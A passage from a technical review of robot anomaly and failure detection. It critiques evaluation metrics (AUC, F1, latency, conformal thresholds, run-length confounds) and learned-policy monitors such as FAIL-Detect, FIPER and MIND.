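Autoencoders are prone to this. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that nonlinear autoencoders, like PCA, can rebuild some data far from the training set almost perfectly. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem when normal data come in several kinds. Suppose a pair of readings is always (*x*, 0) when the tool moves freely and (0, *y*) when it touches the part. A linear model that can rebuild both kinds can also rebuild any sum of them, so it accepts (3, 3),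 which neither stage produces.

As a remedy, Yamaç and colleagues train the network to restore distorted normal samples to their clean versions, and penalise it if its output is too close to the distorted one. This improved detection in their experiments on images, but it can be relied on only for the kinds of distortion used in training, so an engineer would still need to guess how a rough casting changes the force signal.

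The polishing result could also have a simpler cause. If the normal test windows contained more moments when the tool first touched the part, they might have been hard to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to the surface. Comparing windows from the same stage of each run would test this.

### Good AUCs and poor alarms

A detector with a high AUC can still miss every abnormal window if its threshold is badly chosen. Suppose 99 of 100 normal windows score between 1 and 3, and one, recorded as the plug touched the connector, scores 10. Twenty abnormal windows score between 5 and 9. The AUC is 0.99, but if the threshold is set at the largest normal score, 10, the detector flags none of the 20. A threshold of 4 would catch them all with one false alarm.

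The F1 score measures performance at a particular threshold. If TP is the number of abnormal windows flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of abnormal windows missed, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the example, F1 is 0 at a threshold of 10 and 40/41, or 0.98, at a threshold of 4.

Grambow and colleagues calculated F1 with thresholds set from normal data, with the best threshold for all failures in a task, and with the best threshold for each failure. They measured detection latency, shown in the last column, with the best threshold for each failure.

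| Failure | F1, threshold from normal data | F1, best for the task | F1, best for the failure | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging: human push | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 3 |
| Plugging: misaligned plug | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 31 |
| Plugging: displaced target | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 180 |
| Plugging: wrong connector | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 53 |
| Plugging: missing plug | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
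| Screwing: missing screw | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Screwing: blocked hole | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 39 |
| Screwing: misalignment | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Screwing: missing thread | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 92 |
| Polishing: human push | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 182 |
| Polishing: rough surface | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Polishing: wrong sandpaper | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Polishing: displaced part | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
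| Polishing: simulated defect | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 6 |

In two rows, the threshold chosen for the task performs slightly better than the one chosen for the failure. That should be impossible on the same windows, so differences of 0.01 mean little here.

Four plugging failures have AUCs of at least 0.98 but F1 scores of only 0.50 to 0.82 when thresholds are set from normal data. The gap is largest for the human push in polishing, which has an AUC of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.22. Grambow and colleagues say their thresholds perform similarly to the best threshold for each task. This overstates their performance on the four plugging failures, for which the task's best threshold gives F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.90.

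A low F1 score can result from a threshold that is too high or too low. At least some of the team's thresholds seem to have been too low, since variation in the robot's starting pose caused false alarms in live tests.

*AnoF-Diff* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of forceful tool use such as tightening nuts, also distinguishes between the F1 score with a threshold set from normal runs and the best F1 score on the labelled test data. Reporting both is good practice because the gap between them shows how much a detector's performance depends on choosing the threshold well.

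### High F1 scores from an alarm that is always on

F1 can also make a useless detector look good. If a share *p* of the windows is abnormal, an alarm that never switches off catches every abnormal window, and a share *p* of its alarms is correct. Its score is therefore

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

A detector that flags every window has an F1 score of 0.18 when 10 percent of the windows are abnormal, but 0.89 when 80 percent are. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if a detector's scores contain no information, the threshold that flags everything has the highest expected F1.

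This may explain the result for the missing screw, which has an AUC of 0.51 but a best F1 of 0.88. An alarm that was always on would have an F1 of 0.88 if 79 percent of the test windows were abnormal, and 0.93 if 87 percent were. The reported F1 is 0.93 for the rough surface, the wrong sandpaper and the displaced part. The detector ranked windows worse than guessing would for these three failures, so it is hard to see how it could have reached 0.93 without flagging almost every window. Grambow and colleagues suspect that F1 gave false alarms too little weight, and call for better measures.

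The missing screw also has an F1 of 0.83 with thresholds from normal data, which is harder to explain. Perhaps these thresholds cause many false alarms. Or perhaps one signal changed enough to exceed its own threshold when the screw was missing, but the AUC came from an overall error that masked the change. F1 alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the false-alarm rate would.

Other researchers found a missing screw much easier to detect than a damaged one. Leporowski, Tola and colleagues (2021), in *AURSAD*, recorded 2,045 runs in which a small arm moved screws from one plate to another. Of these, 1,420 were normal, 218 had no screw, 221 had a screw with a damaged thread, 183 had an unwanted washer and three had a damaged hole. *Detecting Faults during Automatic Screwdriving* (2021), by the same team, reports an F1 score of 0.94 for the missing screw, 0.79 for the washer and only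 0.51 for the damaged screw, although the team had filed the threads down aggressively to make the difference clear.

These results for the missing screw are much stronger than the 0.88, because only about 11 percent of the runs lacked a screw, so an alarm that was always on would score 0.19. One of the team's first networks labelled every run "missing screw".

The AURSAD classifiers had an advantage over Grambow and colleagues' methods because they trained on labelled examples of each fault, but the sensors probably matter too. The AURSAD recordings include the torque measured by the screwdriver, which should differ when there is nothing to tighten. With only the screwdriver's seven signals, the F1 for a missing screw was still 0.93. Grambow and colleagues list only signals from the arm. In their recordings, the average force range was 27 newtons without a screw and 37 in normal runs, and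 the weaker signal may be easy to reconstruct. For an engineer with this problem, adding a torque signal from the tool is probably more useful than trying another neural network.

### Latencies of zero milliseconds

During each abnormal run, an operator marked the moment the failure occurred, and Grambow and colleagues measured latency from that mark to the first alarm. The average latency was zero for five of the 14 failures and 2 or 3 milliseconds for two more.

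These figures can't be the detector's true reaction times. The robot records a reading every 2 milliseconds, so 3 milliseconds after a failure, only one or two of the 100 readings in the window were recorded after it. The operator's reaction time is also far longer than 3 milliseconds.

Late labels are a more natural explanation for a measured latency of zero than the team's suspicion that operators labelled some failures before they happened. An early label should make the detector look slower, unless the detector was already raising a false alarm. With a late label, if a plug jams at 10.0 seconds, the detector reacts at 10.1 and the operator marks the failure at 10.3, the measured latency is zero because the alarm is already on when the label starts.

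A detector that raises an alarm constantly also has zero latency. This probably explains the zero latencies for the three polishing failures with AUCs below 0.25, and perhaps the one for the missing screw. The missing plug has an AUC of 0.99, so a badly timed label is a more likely explanation in that case. Grambow and colleagues also suspect that false alarms caused the very short latencies for the human push in plugging and the misaligned screwdriver. A short latency means little unless the false-alarm rate at the same threshold is also known.

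Badly timed labels also affect the AUC and F1. If the operator is 0.3 seconds late, 150 readings from after the failure are labelled "normal", and a detector that correctly flags them is scored as raising false alarms. *MAIA* (2026) makes the timing explicit by labelling each time step separately from the outcome of the task. Its model predicts both whether an anomaly will occur within the next few steps and what share of those steps will be abnormal. The share distinguishes a window with one abnormal reading from a window full of them, but someone still has to place the labels accurately. Timing them from a video or the first jump in force would be more precise than relying on a person's reactions.

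### A threshold that follows the task

Grambow and colleagues use the same thresholds throughout a run, and acknowledge that future methods should allow for the higher variance during contact. Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017) had already built such a method for a robot that feeds people. *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder* presents this method, the LSTM-VAE, which Brockmann and colleagues later tested on their pick-and-place arm.

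The robot, a two-armed PR2, scooped up food and brought it to a person's mouth. Twenty times a second, the detector read 17 signals: sound volume, three components of the force on the spoon, seven joint torques, and the positions of the spoon and the mouth. The detector used an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier readings, so it needed no sliding window.

Park and colleagues made the penalty on the codes depend on progress through the task. In an ordinary variational autoencoder, the penalty pulls every code towards the same Gaussian, centred on zero. In their version, the centre moved steadily from a starting value to a final value over each training run, which encouraged the network to give the start and end of a feeding movement different codes.

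For each reading, the decoder produced a mean and a spread for every signal. The anomaly score was the negative logarithm of the reading's likelihood under that distribution. The team then ran the trained network on further normal runs and collected pairs of codes and scores. From these, a regression method learned the score *ŝ*(*z*) to expect for a given code *z*. The threshold was

η = *ŝ*(*z*) + *c*

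where the constant *c* controlled the sensitivity.

Suppose normal scores are about 2 while the spoon moves through the air and about 9 while it touches the mouth. A fixed threshold has to be above 9 to avoid raising an alarm at every bite, so it misses a knock in mid-air that scores 6. With *c* = 3, the varying threshold is 5 in the air and 12 at the mouth, so the detector catches the knock without those false alarms. Using the varying threshold is the same as subtracting the expected score and applying a fixed threshold to the difference. The subtraction changes the order of the scores, so it can also improve the AUC.

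Park and colleagues chose 12 types of anomaly by analysing how feeding could go wrong, including a touch by the user, a noise in the room, a spoon that missed the mouth and a frozen system. Most of the paper's 1,555 feeding runs were training data. The test used 352 runs, 160 of them abnormal, with eight people. Each person's runs were checked by a detector trained on data from the other seven people and on 1,203 additional normal runs.

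The AUC was 0.871, compared with 0.808 for the next-best method, another LSTM autoencoder, and 0.738 for a one-class support vector machine. The varying threshold also gave a higher true-positive rate than a fixed one at the same false-alarm rate. However, the participants were able-bodied and were told to keep their upper bodies still and to act out many of the anomalies. The movements of people who need such a robot may vary more.

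One weakness of this method is that the threshold depends on a code computed from the same readings as the score. If an anomaly in mid-air produces a code typical of contact, the threshold rises when it should stay low. Lin and colleagues instead add artificial noise only to the forces and torques and train a network to remove it, leaving the gripper's pose intact as context. The score therefore depends on whether the forces fit the pose.

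A threshold that follows the task would probably help most with the plugging failures, where the scores already separate normal from abnormal windows well. It would do little for rough castings if they are easier to rebuild than polished ones at every stage. Engineers still have to choose *c*, and the AUC of 0.871 doesn't measure how well the feeding robot would have done with a value chosen from normal runs alone, for instance by a conformal method, which sets the threshold to limit the rate of false alarms.

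## Monitoring learned robot controllers with data from successful runs

For most of the robots described so far, the normal data were fault-free recordings of a programmed routine. A controller learned from human demonstrations, which roboticists call a policy, does not follow a fixed routine. At each step, a neural network turns camera images and joint positions into a short plan of movements. With the same network, the robot may grasp a cup from the side in one run and from above in the next. It can also fail when every motor and sensor works, because the network produced a bad plan or because the scene differs from the demonstrations.

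For a robot with a learned controller, normal data are runs in which it completed its task. Engineers let the controller attempt the task many times and keep the successful runs. Labelling takes little effort because somebody only has to check the outcome of each run, but the labels are coarse. A run in which the robot fumbles and recovers counts as normal throughout, while a failed run counts as abnormal from its first step, even if nothing went wrong until the last few seconds.

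Some monitors also train on labelled failures, but collecting enough different kinds is hard. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, show several ways a single controller failed to put a square nut on a peg. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, ended up tilted on the peg, or stayed on the table. Their system, FAIL-Detect, trains only on successful runs. It gives each moment of a run an anomaly score and compares the score with a threshold that changes over the run.

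### Scores for observations and plans

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores. Two of the best were random network distillation (RND) and a new score called logpZO.

RND starts with a neural network whose weights are random and stay fixed. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output on data from successful runs. The output has no meaning, but the second network learns to match it only for the kind of data in its training set, so a large gap between the two outputs indicates unfamiliar data. In FAIL-Detect, both networks receive the current observation *O* and the planned actions *A*:

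score = ‖*f*_fixed(*A*, *O*) − *f*_trained(*A*, *O*)‖²

The logpZO score uses only the observation. During training, a network receives a mixture of an observation and random Gaussian noise *Z*, namely *O* + *s*(*Z* − *O*) with *s* between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the direction *Z* − *O*. To score a new observation, the program takes one step in the predicted direction and measures how far the result is from zero:

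*Ẑ* = *O* + *f*(*O*, 0), score = ‖*Ẑ*‖²

logpZO resembles MVT-Flow, which also converts normal data into Gaussian noise, but it leaves out the term for how much the network stretches the data. That term is hard to estimate when an observation has thousands of numbers. The one-step version is also further from a true likelihood than its name suggests. The noise used in training is independent of the observation and averages zero, so a perfectly trained network would return *Ẑ* = 0 for every normal observation. The score would then come from the network's errors on unfamiliar data, much as in RND.

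For comparison, the team used an earlier monitor called STAC, which uses only the controller's actions. A learned controller usually carries out only the first part of its plan before making a new one, so successive plans overlap. STAC samples 256 plans each time and measures how much the overlapping parts differ. On the nut task this took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds for logpZO. The team left STAC out of its tests on real robots because it was too slow.

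### Conformal calibration

A score needs a threshold, and here the only data for setting one come from successful runs. Conformal calibration turns such runs into a threshold with a known limit on false alarms, whatever the score. Engineers set aside *M* successful runs that they did not use for training and note the highest score in each. They sort these maxima and set the threshold at the *k*-th smallest, where

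*k* = ⌈(*M* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and δ is the share of successful runs in which the operator will accept a false alarm.

Suppose nine successful runs have the maxima 2.0, 2.3, 2.4, 2.8, 3.1, 3.3, 3.6, 4.0 and 5.2, and the operator accepts false alarms in 20 percent of successful runs. Then *k* = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest maximum, 4.0. If a tenth successful run comes from the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking from lowest to highest. The probability that it comes ninth or tenth, and so exceeds 4.0, is 2 in 10.

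A limit of 5 percent is impossible with the same nine runs, because the formula gives *k* = 10 and there are only nine scores. A 5 percent limit needs at least 19 runs, and with 19 the threshold is the largest of the runs' maximum scores. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task at this level.

Taking one maximum per run matters for two reasons. First, successive readings within a run depend on one another, so the ranking argument fails if each reading counts separately. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) points out that with one number per run, only whole runs need to be interchangeable. Second, false alarms accumulate over a run. If each of 50 steps had an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 92 percent of successful runs would have at least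 one.

Even when its assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only on average over the sets of runs the engineers might have recorded, so the false-alarm rate for a particular set can be higher. With 19 runs and the threshold set at their highest score, there is a 14 percent chance (0.9¹⁹) that the true rate is above 10 percent. Even the average rate of 5 percent means ten false alarms a day for a robot that completes 200 tasks daily.

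New successful runs must also resemble the calibration runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that the runs must be independent and come from the same distribution. According to the study of two-armed robots, changes in the surroundings, worn hardware and drifting sensors all violate this condition in service. Operators often want a reliable monitor most in these circumstances.

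Conformal calibration sets no limit on missed failures. If a score were pure noise, the method would still keep false alarms at 5 percent of successful runs, but the monitor would miss about 95 percent of failed runs of the same length. To bound the share of missed failures, engineers would need a sample of the failures the robot will have in service.

FAIL-Detect uses a version of the method in which the threshold changes during the task. The program divides the calibration runs into two groups. It uses the first group to calculate the average score at each step, μ*ₜ*. It then finds the largest deviation from that average in each run of the second group, and sets the width *h* to a high quantile of these deviations. In the simplest version, the threshold is μ*ₜ* + *h*. If successful runs average 1 while the arm is reaching and 4 while it is grasping, and *h* is 2, the threshold is 3 during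 the reach and 6 during the grasp. Park and colleagues also varied the threshold for their feeding robot, but based it on the content of the readings. Because FAIL-Detect's threshold depends on elapsed time, a robot that succeeds at its second attempt to grasp may have a score above the threshold simply because it is late.

### FAIL-Detect's results

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. To test it under changed conditions, they raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through simulated runs, as if somebody had bumped it. With the real robot, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one.

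The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm gets 0.5. Choosing the best anomaly score in each setting gave an average balanced accuracy of about 0.76 in simulation and 0.74 on the real robot. These figures are upper limits, because an operator would have to choose a score without seeing test results. On the simulated tasks, logpZO was among the top three scores in 11 of 16 comparisons and RND in 10.

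When conditions changed on the real robot, most scores did worse with thresholds calibrated under the original conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Recalibrating on successes from the new conditions helped, but someone has to notice the change and collect those runs. Xu and colleagues remark that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps ought to count as failures. An operator might want to know about them, but can't predict which runs will fail from a monitor that flags nearly everything in a new setting.

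The real-robot tests also had few calibration runs, and in one setting only 12 runs determined the width of the band. The lowest limit on the false-alarm rate that 12 runs can support is 1 in 13, or 7.7 percent, which is above the team's target of 5 percent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a more recent monitor with the same kind of band, also uses a plain quantile without the correction for small samples, and describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

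### FIPER and the rule that both scores must agree

An unusual scene doesn't always lead to failure. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, try to distinguish harmless novelty from signs of failure by scoring observations and actions separately. Their monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds at the same time. Hornung and colleagues needed an alarm from only one of their arm's two detectors.

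The observation score also uses RND, but its two networks receive only the observation, without the planned actions. As in FAIL-Detect, they receive the controller's compressed version of the camera image. The controller has learned to discard details that don't affect its task, so a new poster on the wall should change this score less than it would change a score calculated from the raw image. The compression also lets the team train RND on just a few dozen runs.

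The action score measures how much the controller's possible plans vary. At each decision, FIPER samples between 30 and 256 plans from the network. For each future moment in the plans, it divides the space around the gripper into cells and finds the share *p* of plans in each cell. It then calculates the entropy for that moment, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, and adds up the entropies over the plan.

Entropy works better than the spread of the plans when a task has several good solutions. Suppose half of the plans pass an obstacle 10 centimetres to the left and half pass it 10 centimetres to the right. The standard deviation is 10 centimetres, but the entropy is only 1 bit because the controller has two clear options. If the plans are instead distributed evenly over eight cells between those positions, some lead straight into the obstacle. The standard deviation falls to about 6 centimetres, while the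 entropy rises to 3 bits.

FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent decisions, so one strange image is less likely to cause an alarm. Römer and colleagues tested it on five tasks. In simulation, an arm sorted blocks into boxes (Sorting), an arm stacked blocks (Stacking), and a controller pushed a T-shaped object into place (PushT). On real robots, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel (Pretzel) and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table (PushChair). The team calibrated FIPER on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. Most test runs had changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size.

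They also proposed a measure that rewards early alarms, which they call timestep-wise accuracy and later work calls time-weighted accuracy. If a monitor flags a failed run at step *t* and the longest run has *T* steps, the monitor gets a credit of 1 − *t*/*T* instead of 1:

time-weighted accuracy = ½ (average credit over failed runs + share of successful runs without an alarm)

Suppose *T* is 40. One monitor flags every failure at step 10 but also flags 30 percent of the successes, so it scores ½(0.75 + 0.70) = 0.725. A second monitor flags every failure at step 30 and no successes, so it scores ½(0.25 + 1) = 0.625. The second monitor has the higher balanced accuracy, 1 compared with 0.85.

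The table gives averages over the five tasks for each way of combining the scores and setting the thresholds:

| Alarm when | Threshold | True-positive rate | False-alarm rate | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Separate for each step | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Both scores are high | Conformal constant | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
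| Either score is high | Separate for each step | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Either score is high | Conformal band | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Either score is high | Conformal constant | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The first row shows FIPER's main result. It predicted 91 percent of failures and flagged them, on average, 30 percent of the way through the maximum run length. Its time-weighted accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.60 for logpZO, the best of four earlier methods.

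FIPER also raises false alarms in 35 percent of successful runs. If a controller fails in ten of every 100 runs, FIPER at these rates would flag about nine of the failures and 32 of the successes, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. The averages also give the 20 test runs of the chair task as much weight as the 800 runs of block stacking. Counting every run equally gives 86 percent of failures predicted and false alarms in 42 percent of successes. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that FIPER may not be accurate enough for an assembly line, where each false alarm is costly.

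The paper also proves a limit on false alarms for the conformal band and the conformal constant. If each score stays below its threshold throughout 95 percent of successful runs, an alarm that requires both scores to exceed their thresholds can occur in at most 5 percent of those runs. The limit doesn't apply to the headline result in the first row, whose thresholds treat every step separately. This makes the monitor faster and more sensitive but allows false alarms to accumulate over the run.

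Even with conformal thresholds, the false-alarm rates of 13 and 16 percent are above the intended 1 to 10 percent, probably mainly because the guarantee assumes unchanged conditions and most of the test runs had new conditions. The team also trained and calibrated RND on the same runs, which tends to make the calibration scores too low.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), Römer, Seeliger and colleagues moved from scoring observations to measuring how much a small group of networks, trained on the same data, disagree about what to do. They argue that for large controllers trained on many tasks, an unusual observation is not a reliable sign of coming failure. The newer score detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods.

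### A clock with no sensors

FIPER's test runs usually ended as soon as the robot succeeded, while failed runs usually went on longer, often until a time limit. A monitor could therefore score well just by flagging any run that went on long enough. *EgoOddball*, an audit by Li, Fan and colleagues (November 2026), measured how well by using a clock as the monitor. The clock's anomaly score is the number of steps since the run began, and it has no access to images, positions or actions. The audit gave it the same calibration runs, types of threshold and choice of settings as FIPER.

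The lengths of the test runs alone determine the best balanced accuracy that any such clock can reach. Let *F*_S(τ) be the share of successful runs that last at most τ steps, and *F*_F(τ) the same share for failed runs. *D* is the largest amount by which the first exceeds the second at any τ:

*D* = max over τ of [*F*_S(τ) − *F*_F(τ)]

best balanced accuracy = (1 + *D*)/2

A clock set to τ raises an alarm in exactly those runs that last longer than τ. Its true-positive rate is therefore 1 − *F*_F(τ), and the share of successes without a false alarm is *F*_S(τ). Their average is ½[1 + *F*_S(τ) − *F*_F(τ)], and choosing the τ that maximises *F*_S(τ) − *F*_F(τ) gives the formula.

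Suppose four successful runs last 10, 12, 15 and 30 steps, and five failed runs last 25, 40, 40, 40 and 40. At τ = 30, all the successes have ended but only one failure has, so *D* = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The clock flags four of the five failures and no successes, which gives the best balanced accuracy, 0.9.

This limit assumes that somebody picks τ after seeing the test runs. The clock in the main comparison had to set its threshold from the lengths of successful calibration runs:

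| Task | Best possible clock, balanced accuracy | Calibrated clock, balanced accuracy | FIPER, balanced accuracy | Calibrated clock, time-weighted | FIPER, time-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.76 | 0.726 | 0.661 | 0.511 | 0.542 |
| Stacking | 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 |
| PushT | 1.00 | 0.971 | 0.712 | 0.525 | 0.554 |
| Pretzel | 0.90 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.498 | 0.676 |
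| PushChair | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.833 | 0.836 |

The clock had higher balanced accuracy than FIPER on three tasks and matched it on a fourth. Its lead was clear on Sorting and PushT, but the two real-robot tasks have only 20 test runs each. In PushT, every failed run reached the 38-step limit, and hardly any successful run did.

Sorting has a lower limit because some of its failed runs are short. Römer and colleagues ended a run early when a block fell off the table outside its box. In Stacking, the calibrated clock never raised an alarm, largely because of bad luck with the type of threshold. A clock set to the 95th percentile of the lengths of the successful calibration runs would have caught 99 percent of the failures and flagged 3.5 percent of the successes.

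On PushT, both monitors caught nearly all the failures. The large gap between them comes mostly from false alarms, which affected 6 percent of successful runs with the clock and 56 percent with FIPER. Most of FIPER's correct alarms also came before the step at which the clock would have gone off, so the gap is not evidence that FIPER also works by waiting.

Run length can still raise a monitor's score even if the monitor doesn't wait, because a longer run has more opportunities for an alarm. Suppose a monitor raises alarms at random, with a 2 percent chance at every step. It flags 33 percent of successful runs that last 20 steps and 54 percent of failed runs that last 38. Its balanced accuracy is 0.60, even though its alarms are unrelated to what the robot is doing.

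The problem is common. Li and colleagues calculated the clock's limit for 25 published sets of runs from three research projects and found it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. Many of these sets are variants of the same task, so they are not independent. In the other four, many or all of the successful runs also lasted until the time limit. The FAIL-Detect team has not published its runs, so the clock's limit for them is unknown.

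To test the cause directly, Li and colleagues ran GR00T N1.7, a pretrained robot controller, in 816 new simulated runs of four tasks. They let every run continue for a fixed number of steps, whether or not the robot had succeeded, so all runs of a task had the same length. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500. When they cut the same runs off at the moment of success, it rose to 0.965, with the clock flagging every failure and 7 percent of the successes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows almost automatically from the design. The test could only show whether successes come well before the step limit, and in these tasks they did.

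### Why elapsed time still counts

Operators can reasonably use elapsed time to detect failures. If a robot usually folds a towel in 40 seconds and is still pulling at it after 90, something has probably gone wrong, and a timer is a simple way to catch that. Monitors should not exclude time just because a timer alone can score well. The timer is a useful baseline because it shows how much of a result an engineer could get without cameras or neural networks.

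A timer can't give much warning of a failure. Its time-weighted accuracy was never significantly higher than FIPER's, and was clearly lower on Stacking and Pretzel. Römer and colleagues designed this measure to account for how early a failure is detected. They had already noticed that adding up scores over a whole run detects failures mainly because failed runs last longer, and they chose sliding windows partly to avoid this.

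Time-weighted accuracy is only a partial safeguard. A clock tuned with hindsight about the test runs could have reached 0.646 on Stacking and 0.570 on PushT, slightly above FIPER. The measure can also reward false alarms. If a monitor raises an alarm at step 2 for no good reason and the robot drops a block at step 50, the monitor gets almost full credit because the run eventually failed. The surgical-robot study is stricter because annotators marked the onset of each failure, and it counts a detection only if the score is above the threshold at or after that onset.

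### Comparing runs still in progress

Comparing monitors at a fixed moment also removes the clock's advantage. Li and colleagues took the runs still going at one quarter of the maximum run length and checked which ones the monitor had already flagged. All these runs have lasted equally long at that point, so a clock cannot separate them and scores exactly 0.5.

FIPER's balanced accuracy at this point was 0.547 on Sorting, 0.601 on Stacking, 0.533 on PushT and 0.669 on Pretzel. It was reliably above 0.5 only on Sorting and Stacking. On PushT it was no better than chance at the quarter, halfway or three-quarter point. For PushChair, too few successful runs were still in progress to calculate a figure. The observation score alone did at least as well as FIPER on Sorting and Stacking, scoring 0.575 and 0.650.

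These figures are low partly because a run counts as a failure even before anything has gone wrong. If a block slips at step 40, no monitor can detect the slip at step 19. By the three-quarter point, most successful runs have ended, and those that remain are slow, so they may look more like failures than a typical success does.

SAFE, a monitor that learns from labelled failures, simplifies this idea by scoring every run of a task only up to the length of the shortest run. Every run therefore lasts through the scored period, but on four of FIPER's tasks that period is only 16 to 24 percent of the maximum length.

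Comparing at a fixed moment can also change which method looks best. On Sorting, Li and colleagues ranked five detectors and the clock by balanced accuracy, first over whole runs and then at the quarter point. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 14 changed order. Among the five detectors alone, the reversal is less certain, because the confidence interval includes the possibility that the two rankings are unrelated. An engineer choosing a monitor for Sorting should therefore test several candidates further instead of choosing the top method from either ranking.

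Li and colleagues also tested whether camera images improve a monitor that already uses the time and the robot's positions and actions. They trained simple classifiers on earlier labelled runs, froze them and recorded 1,248 new runs of two simulated tasks. Adding a measure of how unusual the image looked raised the AUC by 0.0035. The increase was statistically significant but far below 0.02, which the team had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile gain. They tested only one basic image score, so a better one might add more. The controller also uses the camera, so its actions already carry some visual information.

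### Settings chosen on separate runs

The published FIPER results are optimistic for another reason. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that gave the highest time-weighted accuracy on the test runs, across all five tasks. The results are therefore upper limits, like those of the classifiers tuned on ToBi's faults.

Li and colleagues split each task's test runs into two groups, chose the settings on one group and measured performance on the other, then swapped the groups. Compared with the original way of choosing the settings, this lowered FIPER's time-weighted accuracy by 0.040 on average but hardly changed its balanced accuracy.

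Most of the fall came from Pretzel, where it was 0.153. That task has 20 test runs, so each group had only about ten, and one or two unusual runs could change which settings scored best. The average fall over the other four tasks was about 0.01. The average over all five tasks, 0.040, is nearly as large as FIPER's published lead of 0.05 over logpZO. But Römer and colleagues chose the settings for the rival methods in the same way, so the rivals' results are probably too high as well, and FIPER may still be ahead.

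## Detectors tested on few real failures and many artificial ones

FIPER's two real-robot tasks had only 20 test runs each. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) had about as few runs on a physical robot, but it also tested its monitor, MIND, on hundreds of simulated runs. The study therefore shows how results from many simulated failures compare with results from a few real ones. MIND learns from labelled failures as well as successes.

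### Reading a controller's internal features

MIND monitors vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. At each step, a layer near the middle of the network produces vectors of up to several thousand numbers. Almost all of these numbers are non-zero, and none has a clear meaning by itself, because the network spreads each quantity it uses over many of them.

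To separate these quantities, Ahmed and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoders described earlier compress their input, but this one turns each vector into four times as many numbers, called features, and keeps most of them at zero. It rebuilds a vector *x* as a sum of directions *uᵢ*, each multiplied by the strength αᵢ of one feature:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ αᵢ*uᵢ*, loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

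The second term of the loss penalises active features, so the network learns to rebuild each vector from only a few. For OpenVLA, a controller with seven billion parameters, the autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active in any one vector. The anomaly score does not use the reconstruction error.

A program then checks each feature against a fixed list of facts, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper closes next". It names the feature after a fact if the fact is true at least 90 percent of the time when the feature is active, and the feature is active in at least 5 percent of the cases where the fact is true. The monitor uses only named features.

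For each of them it records five numbers at every step: whether the feature is active, the share of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was active, and how often it switched on or off in the last 16. A logistic regression combines these numbers into a weighted sum, which is the anomaly score. From failed runs, training uses only the frames after the failure began, which count as abnormal. The score must stay above a threshold for three frames in a row to raise an alarm, and the threshold is set so that about 5 percent of successful training runs would cause a false one.

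Because the score is a sum, engineers can see which features raised it. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, the controller probably sent the close command too early. A language model turns this record into a short diagnosis, but it got the type of failure right in only 15 of 48 simulated OpenVLA failures.

### From simulation to a physical robot

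The simulated tests used three controllers. One of them, π0.5, rarely failed, so the team moved objects by up to 13 centimetres and rotated them by up to 45 degrees to make 30 percent of its attempts fail.

The physical robot, a Franka arm with a six-jointed hand, was also controlled by π0.5. In one task it had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and in the other it had to stack two cups inside a third. It failed 11 of 19 attempts at the stove task and 14 of 22 at the cup task. Because there were so few attempts, the team scored each one with a monitor trained on all the others.

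| Controller and task | AUC, named features | 95% interval | AUC, full vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, "Spatial" tasks, simulated | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
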